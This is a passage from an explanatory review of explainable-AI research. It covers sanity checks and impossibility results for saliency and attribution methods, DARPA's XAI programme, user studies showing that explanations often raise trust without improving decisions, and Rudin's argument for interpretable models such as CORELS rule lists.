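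Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, but its output looks strikingly like that of guided backpropagation. The researchers traced the similarity to the design of convolutional networks. In a network with one small filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. Across a plain wall the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient stays constant until the wall ends. Even a network with random weights therefore produces maps that highlight edges. Since edges usually lie on the object, a person who expects the network to rely on the object will find the map convincing.

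### The replies, and what survives them

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The team included Samek, Müller and other developers of LRP, whose explanations change little under randomisation, so they had a stake in the test's validity, but their arguments don't depend on it.

They began with a contradiction between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in a test that randomized the model's weights, but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in one that replaced important patches with blurred ones. They proposed two explanations for the contradiction.

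One problem is that noise scores well. The similarity index is close to zero for two unrelated random pictures, so a method that ignored the network and produced random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Work on gradient shattering showed that gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may be partly why they pass the test so easily.

Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep dominating after randomisation. Suppose a unit has two groups with the same number of inputs, and the values in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If random weights give the group with larger values a positive total, the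 other group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, but can't rank the methods that pass. They accept the test's premise that an explanation must depend on the model.

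Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that trained and random networks produced similar maps because of the images chosen for the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network will too. Similar maps therefore don't prove that the saliency method is bad.

They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each trained network, and both photographs for the random one, so guided backpropagation can depend on what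 a network has learned. However, the evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

The narrow form of the original result survives. If a map stays the same after the layers that tell a cat from a dog have become random, and the network's answers have changed, then the map is no evidence about how the network tells them apart. Guided backpropagation failed in this way on ordinary photographs, and Yona and Greenfeld's espresso doesn't change that. It also fits the theoretical work by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues. What doesn't survive is the use of the test as a league table, or the idea that passing it is much of an achievement. Three tests give three different verdicts on the same methods:

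| Method | Random weights | Remove-and-retrain | Blurred patches, no retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | Pass | Worse than random | Poor |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Worse than random | Poor |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Worse than random | Good |

The last column should probably get the least weight. Without retraining, some of the drop may still occur because the images are unfamiliar to the model, although blurring disturbs an image less than noise does.

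### The same model with a different zero

An explanation can also change when it shouldn't. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it out. The invented loan model shows the trick. Suppose the lender stores debt as the difference from £20,000, so that the applicant's £12,000 becomes −8. To keep every decision the same, it also subtracts a constant 6:

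score = 0.1 × income − 0.3 × (debt − 20) + 0.2 × years in current job − 6

The applicant still scores −0.2, and the gradient for debt is still −0.3, but gradient times input now gives debt +2.4 points instead of −3.6. The debt that was the main reason for refusal now counts in the applicant's favour, although the lender has changed only how it records the debt.

Kindermans and colleagues compared explanations for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with pixel values stored from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. The maps from gradient times input and from LRP with the basic rule changed. Integrated gradients changed if the baseline was zero but not if it was a black image, because black's pixel value shifts with the data. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was smoothing.

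A shift that varies from pixel to pixel can distort an explanation more than a uniform one. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and calculated a shift that would make it appear in the explanation of a digit. The cat appeared even in maps from integrated gradients with a black baseline. A person would notice a cat, but they doubt that anyone would notice the same manipulation in sound or text.

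For a loan, the fix is to define the baseline as an applicant rather than a number. If the baseline is an applicant with no debt, which the new encoding stores as −20, integrated gradients gives −0.3 × (−8 + 20) = −3.6, as before. To check this, a validator would have to know how the lender prepared its data.

### When methods disagree

The choice of explanation method matters more when methods disagree, and practitioners report that they often do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist had seen two explanations for the same loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing it in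 one and towards approving it in the other.

The data scientists didn't mind if the numbers differed, since different methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features are debt (−), income (+) and time in the job (+), and another's are income (+), debt (−) and savings (+). Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Their signs also match, so sign agreement is 2/3 too. No feature has the same place in both lists, so rank agreement is 0, as is the measure that requires both place and sign to match. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features chosen by the user.

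One study applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models of criminal risk, credit risk, news topics and photographs. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which had 20 features, than on the criminal-risk data, which had seven. For news, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the area being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

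Some of this disagreement is expected. On the criminal-risk data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so both can be right, as in the example of the two investments. Readers go wrong when they treat both as "the reason" for a prediction.

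Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A lender could presumably also pick whichever explanation gave a convenient reason for refusing someone.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, which avoids having to choose between them. This may help if it produces a model with simpler behaviour. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The approach also doesn't help with a model that a bank already uses.

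### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot answer some questions. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function.

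The questions are about what happens near the case at hand. Would a higher income raise this applicant's score? Does the score respond to income at all? Suppose someone answers by looking only at the attributions. Let *sensitivity* be their worst chance of recognising a model that has the property in question, and *specificity* their worst chance of recognising a model that lacks it. The theorem states that

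specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. So the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the case and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but weighted sums don't, and for weighted sums the attributions give the right answer.

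An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. An applicant earns £20,000, the baseline is £0, and two lenders score applicants on income alone. The first lender's score rises by 0.1 for every £1,000, reaching 2 at £20,000. The second's rises by 0.3 for every £1,000 up to £10,000, where it is 3, then falls by 0.1 for every £1,000, so it is also 2 at £20,000. Both scores are 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires every method in the class to give income an attribution of 2 for both lenders. A pay rise would raise the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second, so the attribution cannot show whether it would help. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the applicant and still get any attribution by changing the curve further away.

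The theorem covers the worst case, and real lenders rarely mark people down for earning more, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar failures in practice. They trained networks on eight standard data sets, five of tables (including credit approvals) and three of images, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because those networks were fairly simple, but on images every method was close to guessing.

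SHAP values still correctly divide the difference between a case and a baseline, despite this result. But it is a mistake to read them as predictions about change, and people make it in serious work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. This is easy for one feature of a loan application, but testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% reliability, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

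*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, of two equally accurate models, one may rely mainly on debt and the other on monthly repayments. A faithful ranking must put debt first for one model and repayments first for the other, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't declare a tie. A computer has checked the proof. A bank that retrains its model every year could therefore truthfully give the same applicant a different main reason each time, with no change in the model's accuracy.

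### How researchers benchmark explanations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regularly test explanations by removing pixels, and now often by putting them back as well. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) test a new image classifier on six data sets with *deletion* and *insertion* curves. For deletion, they remove patches in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plot the probability of the original answer. For insertion, they start from a blank or blurred picture and put the patches back in the same order. The score is the area under each curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

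Such scores can mislead when used to compare different models. Suppose one network's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 during deletion, and another's falls from 0.5 to 0.1 along a curve of the same shape. The second gets the smaller area, and so the better score, only because it started out less confident. Jeanneret and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each curve between its highest and lowest values. But partly deleted images still differ from those the network was trained on, so the flaw that Hooker and colleagues found in 2018 remains.

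Remove-and-retrain is also still common. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* lists users as recent as 2025 and calls the choice of measure contentious. The randomisation idea has spread beyond heatmaps, as the "dead salmon" paper by Méloux and colleagues shows. No common standard has emerged. If a supplier claims that its explanations are the most faithful on the market, the claim could depend on its choice of filler or on not having retrained the network, so a buyer would need to ask about both.

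## The DARPA programme and experiments on users' trust

DARPA's programme tested explanations on people, whereas a method can pass every test of faithfulness without anyone reading its explanations. The programme was half finished and had few results when Gunning and Aha described it in 2019. Since then, experiments inside and outside it have given little support to the common belief that explaining an AI's advice helps people know when to follow it.

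### Eleven teams and three strategies

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Eleven took part, and a twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The plan allowed 18 months for demonstrations and another 30 for evaluations.

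DARPA offered the developers two problem areas. In data analytics, an analyst searches a huge collection of videos, pictures and texts for events of interest, such as two trucks being loaded. A program recommends items, many of them false alarms, and the analyst decides which to report. In autonomy, an operator sends out a simulated drone that has learned by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*). Afterwards the operator reads the drone's explanations and decides which tasks to give it in future. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

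DARPA grouped the techniques into three strategies. *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or so that it produces explanations along with its answers. Raytheon BBN's team built such a system to answer questions about pictures. They matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could report that "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". An explanation like this can be accurate only if the neurons are labelled correctly. The system could also show a heatmap, similar cases from its training data and its reasons for rejecting other answers.

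The University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models as its *interpretable models*. This family includes decision trees and lets a computer calculate probabilities efficiently. The team used them to recognise what people were doing in cooking videos. Users could explore the model, correct it and add background knowledge, which is difficult with an ordinary neural network.

In *model induction*, researchers experiment on a finished model and infer a simpler one from the results, as LIME does. The team at Charles River Analytics looked for where a network represented user-defined concepts, then added or removed those concepts and recorded how the output changed. From this they built a causal model and turned its conclusions into a short narrative for the user. They tried it on a pedestrian detector and on a network that plays the Atari game *Amidar*. Their method needs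 access to the network's internals, although DARPA described model induction as treating the model as a black box.

### From an explanation to appropriate trust

IHMC's team drew up a model of what an explanation should do for a user. The system explains its recommendation, and the explanation changes the user's *mental model*, or picture of how the system works. A more accurate picture helps the user and the system do the task better together. The user's initial trust or mistrust then becomes *appropriate trust*, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

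Any of these steps can fail. A loan officer might like an explanation and learn nothing from it, or might understand the model well and still miss its mistakes. The programme therefore had five measures of an explanation's effectiveness. The last column shows how each applies to the loan officer.

| Measure | What it covers | A possible test at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | Specialists check it against a list |
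| Satisfaction | The user's own rating of the explanation | The officer fills in a questionnaire |
| Mental model | Understanding the system and predicting what it will do | The officer predicts the score of a new applicant |
| Task performance | Success at the job the system supports | The bank counts good lending decisions |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Knowing when to trust the system | The bank compares how often the officer follows right and wrong recommendations |

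Each team was to test its system under four conditions:

- without explanations, using the team's explainable system with the explanations switched off
- with an explanation for every decision
- with partial explanations, to find out which features of an explanation matter
- with a control system, a leading model of the ordinary, unexplained kind

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. The control matters because a team could make its system easier to explain by making it worse, and then show that explanations help people use the worse system.

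Trust is easy to measure badly. In an invented example, a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to lend or refuse, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a correct decision.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Explanations that only raise trust | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92 | 80 |
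| Explanations that improve judgement | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 | 90 |

The officer in the middle row trusts the model most but makes no better decisions than an officer who gets no explanations. Researchers who measured only how much people trusted the model, or how often they agreed with it, would probably judge the middle row to be the success.

### What the programme reported

In 2021, as the programme was ending, Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, gave a total of about 12,700 participants in its user studies. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, often online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. The slides list these lessons, among others:

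- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need the help.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.

The users' preference measures satisfaction, and the officer in the middle row would share it. The last lesson matters most for appropriate trust, but the slides give no effect sizes for it, and some of the experiments described below found the opposite.

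Turek also describes a study of radiologists by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare. Patrick Shafto, who later co-wrote the theory of how people read saliency maps, led the Rutgers team, which explained a classifier by choosing a few training examples that best teach a person how it decides. In this study, the examples were chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. This is a good result for the mental-model measure and for a developer who wants to know when the algorithm will fail, but it doesn't show that the radiologists made better diagnoses.

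Researchers at Berkeley let people give written advice to a self-driving car, and this raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. The advice also made the driving safer, so the extra trust may have been justified.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues on the DARPA programme's Oregon State University team compared two kinds of explanation for a program that plays a simple strategy game. The program controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack something in one of them every turn. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends.

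For each possible action a in a situation s, the program estimates the future score Q(s, a) and picks the action with the highest estimate. A single number doesn't show why one action beats another, so the team had the program learn a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

Q(s, a) = sum over reward types c of Q_c(s, a)

The interface drew each Q_c as a bar. In an invented example, the bars for attacking one fort might show +120 for destroying an enemy and −40 for later harm to friends, a total of 80, while those for attacking another show +70 and −10, a total of 60. The program attacks the first fort, and the bars show that the bigger gain outweighs the greater risk to its friends. The bars are faithful to how the program decides, because it chooses its actions by adding up these same numbers.

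The saliency maps showed which objects each bar depended on. To make them, the researchers changed one property of an object, for example turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the bar changed.

None of the 124 participants had taken an AI course, but 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. Each saw the saliency maps, the reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the program would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. Finally, they wrote a description of how the program made decisions, which the researchers scored.

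People who saw both the saliency maps and the reward bars described the program significantly better than the control group, who saw neither. People who saw only one of the two did not do significantly better than the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled everyone who had seen the reward bars, with or without the maps, they did better than the rest (p = 0.01). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.09).

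The reward bars also revealed a flaw. During training the program had sometimes attacked its friends at random, and it had learned to predict penalties for this even when attacking enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. The evidence that the saliency maps had a particular strength is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the program behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps, but one would expect seven or eight by chance.

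No group, however, got better at predicting the program's choices over the session. When the program made a choice that people found counter-intuitive, every group's predictions were about as bad as random guessing, or worse. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with none predicted best. Some of those with both tried to take everything into account, while someone in the control group correctly guessed that the program would attack the weakest enemy. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups together.

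DARPA's definition of explainable AI includes conveying how a system will behave, so the explanations only partly met it. The game was small and the session lasted two hours, and longer practice might have helped.

The team then changed what people did with the explanations. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* describes a procedure that Dodge, Anderson and colleagues adapted from the US Army's after-action review, which dates from the 1970s. The user writes down what should happen next, watches what the AI does, works out why and records what they have learned. In a quantitative comparison, people who followed this procedure found more of the AI's reasoning flaws than people who had the same explanations without it, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. A bank could use something similar with loan officers at little cost, though none of these studies involved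 assessing loans.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations raise trust because of the information they give about a system, an explanation with no information should have no effect. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, which followed an old experiment at a library copying machine. In the old experiment, a stranger with a few pages to copy asked to go first. When the stranger gave no reason, 60% of people agreed, compared with 94% when the stranger claimed to be in a rush and 93% when the stranger gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

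Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. The other ten got placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

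| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Typical agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

On most of the other trust questions, the placebo group's median answer matched that of the group with real explanations. Both groups also reported a better understanding of the algorithm than the group without explanations did, although the placebos contained no information about it.

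The study is tiny, and all the participants had a background in IT. If placebo explanations had no effect, a gap of four to none between two groups of ten would still turn up about 9% of the time. The salad was also not clearly the wrong choice, because the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives meant giving up much of the result. The method is still useful, because few experiments include a placebo group. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or to the word "because".

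Empty or poor explanations don't always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some were given plausible explanations that did not reflect the AI's reasoning, and fewer of them followed the AI than of those who got no explanation. Most participants leaned towards their own intuition. People have opinions about Eurovision songs that they may not have about calorie counts, which could explain the difference.

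Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they could see how often it was right. This misplaced distrust is the reverse of the placebo problem, and it would count against an accurate model whose faithful explanations look strange. Suppliers would therefore have a reason to prefer explanations that look sensible.

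### A visible formula and a missed mistake

All these explanations left some doubt about whether people could follow them. A weighted sum of two features, shown in full, should remove that doubt. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test how much such a model helps.

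Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The simpler version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount, and the other version used eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the model's prediction. The two versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

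People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at predicting the model's output, so the formula did improve their mental model. But they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this made no difference to their estimates, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

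The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, which was far too much. People who saw the model's formula could have spotted the problem, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw only a black box.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in the design | Did seeing the formula make the mistake harder to correct? |
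| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people more to read and distracted them from the apartment, so they missed its unusual number of bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who knew the formula guessed high and may have stuck close to that figure. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the effect remained, so this anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The warning made people in both groups more accurate, and it can be given without explaining the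 model, as long as there is a way to detect unusual cases.

The formula was still useful to the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the coefficients and looking for a case the model would get wrong. They had time and were looking for errors, like a validator, whereas the participants were trying to get through a list of prices, like a busy loan officer. The participants were also laypeople doing one kind of task, and estate agents might have noticed the number of bathrooms.

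### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Many studies before 2020 found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better than the people. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. With the AI's help, people reached 75%, so letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate still. When an AI is that much better, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their results. Higher accuracy in such a study therefore doesn't show whether people got better at judging when to trust the AI or simply trusted it more.

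Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which gave them a reason not to copy the AI blindly.

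Every participant with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, either LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer, or a researcher picked out a convincing phrase by hand. For the logic questions, where no automatic method worked well, the explanations were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book.

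People shown the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, the AI alone 84%, and people with the AI 89%. Adding LIME's explanation of the predicted answer gave 88% on beer reviews, which was not a significant change, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Handwritten explanations did no better than LIME's, so LIME doesn't seem to be the main reason that explanations didn't help.

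The totals combine two effects that roughly cancelled out. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. This improved their accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it reduced their accuracy when the AI was wrong, much as in the middle row of the loan officer's table. On book reviews, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people easily saw the AI's mistakes there and relied on it less after seeing a few.

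This exception may help reconcile the experiment with DARPA's lesson that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. An explanation can reveal a mistake that the user would recognise, such as when the AI highlights a phrase that obviously means the opposite of what it concluded. But if the user doesn't know the answer either, the same highlight can make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

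In a pilot study, presenting arguments for the AI's second most likely answer as well as its first seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but they also gained less from right advice. The team then tried an adaptive version that presented both arguments only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On beer reviews, 70% of those who got handwritten adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The adaptive explanations would therefore have scored better on the programme's satisfaction measure without significantly improving task performance.

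### What the pooled studies show

The results of a single experiment depend on its task, so reviews that combine many experiments carry more weight. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, is the most useful recent one because it separates the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's advice. It finds that people with an explained AI perform better on average than people with no AI, but that explanations add little to the benefit of the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning design weaknesses that could distort the results, reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), also concluded that explanations were not the main cause of the improvement.

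*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviews user studies of saliency maps and reaches a similar result. The AI's accuracy strongly affected people's performance, while the features of the explanations had surprisingly little influence. A bank that wants better lending decisions would therefore probably gain more from improving its model than from improving its heatmaps. Some individual studies, such as *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), do find benefits, and explanations can help a good deal on some tasks even when the average benefit is small.

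*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. So the claim that explanations build trust is broadly true. But a correlation with trust doesn't distinguish the case in the middle row of the loan officer's table from the one in the bottom row.

Over-reliance on AI may be growing as language models write their explanations in fluent prose. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that written explanations supporting an AI's answer cause over-reliance, because people tend to believe plausible text without checking its facts or logic. It proposes giving such explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, so that the user doesn't ignore good advice.

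People can also check the evidence behind a claim instead of the AI's account of it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (−0.29). Both correlations are small, and they don't show whether the trust or the behaviour came first, but they are consistent with one participant's comment, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A loan officer could do the same by opening the applicant's payslips and credit file before reading why the model recommended a refusal.

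## Using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones

A lender that uses an interpretable model needs no separate explanation, so it doesn't have to ask whether one is faithful. The best-known case for this approach is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an essay published in final form in 2019. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, designs interpretable models and so had a stake in the argument.

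### Rudin's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Where the stakes are high, relying on an unfaithful explanation is dangerous.
3. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for things like income or age, interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
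4. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions based on such data.

To support the first step, Rudin imagines a simple model that agrees with a black box 90% of the time. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and the reader can't tell which. Even a simple model that imitates the black box almost perfectly may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal record.

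The first step is true of an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but many explanations are narrower. "Another £2,000 of income would have been enough" can be exactly right, and a lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin's main objection to counterfactuals like this one is that the smallest change may not be the easiest for the applicant. Post hoc explanations do leave things out, but this matters more to a validator, who has to judge the whole model, than to an applicant contesting one refusal.

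Rudin also points to dangers of opaque models besides unfaithful explanations. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to allow for that.

### A graph without measurements

The third step contradicts a graph that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The graph shows neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the reverse. Gunning and Aha call it a "notional graph". Its axes have no units, and the positions of the methods don't come from an experiment. In the text, Gunning and Aha are more cautious and say only that there "seems to be" a tension between accuracy and explainability.

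Rudin criticised the version of the trade-off chart in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, and asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Putting units on the explainability axis would be hard anyway. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) calls interpretability hard to define and even harder to quantify. This is also a problem for people who deny the trade-off, because they have to decide which models count as interpretable.

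In Rudin's experience, interpretability could improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team improved accuracy more by interpreting its models, because this revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models the team found were simple.

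Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in other domains. When the data are limited or noisy, many different models fit them about equally well. Rudin calls these models the *Rashomon set* and argues that a large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can understand. This is a hypothesis, so someone still has to look for the simple model and measure its accuracy.

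### A rule list against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did this for COMPAS. The team, which included Rudin, wrote an algorithm called CORELS that produces *rule lists*. A rule list checks its rules in order, and the first one that applies decides the output. This one predicts whether someone will be charged with a new crime within two years:

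1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The second rule returns "yes" for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, while a 30-year-old with the same record reaches the last line, which returns "no".

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

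share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The results below use λ = 0.005, which means an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the cases to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm discards a whole family of lists once it can prove that no list in the family beats the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no better list exists among the candidates it was given.

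Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. Rule lists almost identical to the one above were right 66.5% of the time on cases they had not been trained on. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a yes. Neither figure is impressive, since always predicting no would be right for about 54% of these people. Eight other algorithms, including random forests (large collections of decision trees), did not differ significantly in accuracy from the rule lists. But most of them ran with default settings and were given only coarse yes-or-no features, such as an age bracket instead of an exact age, which may have lowered their accuracy.

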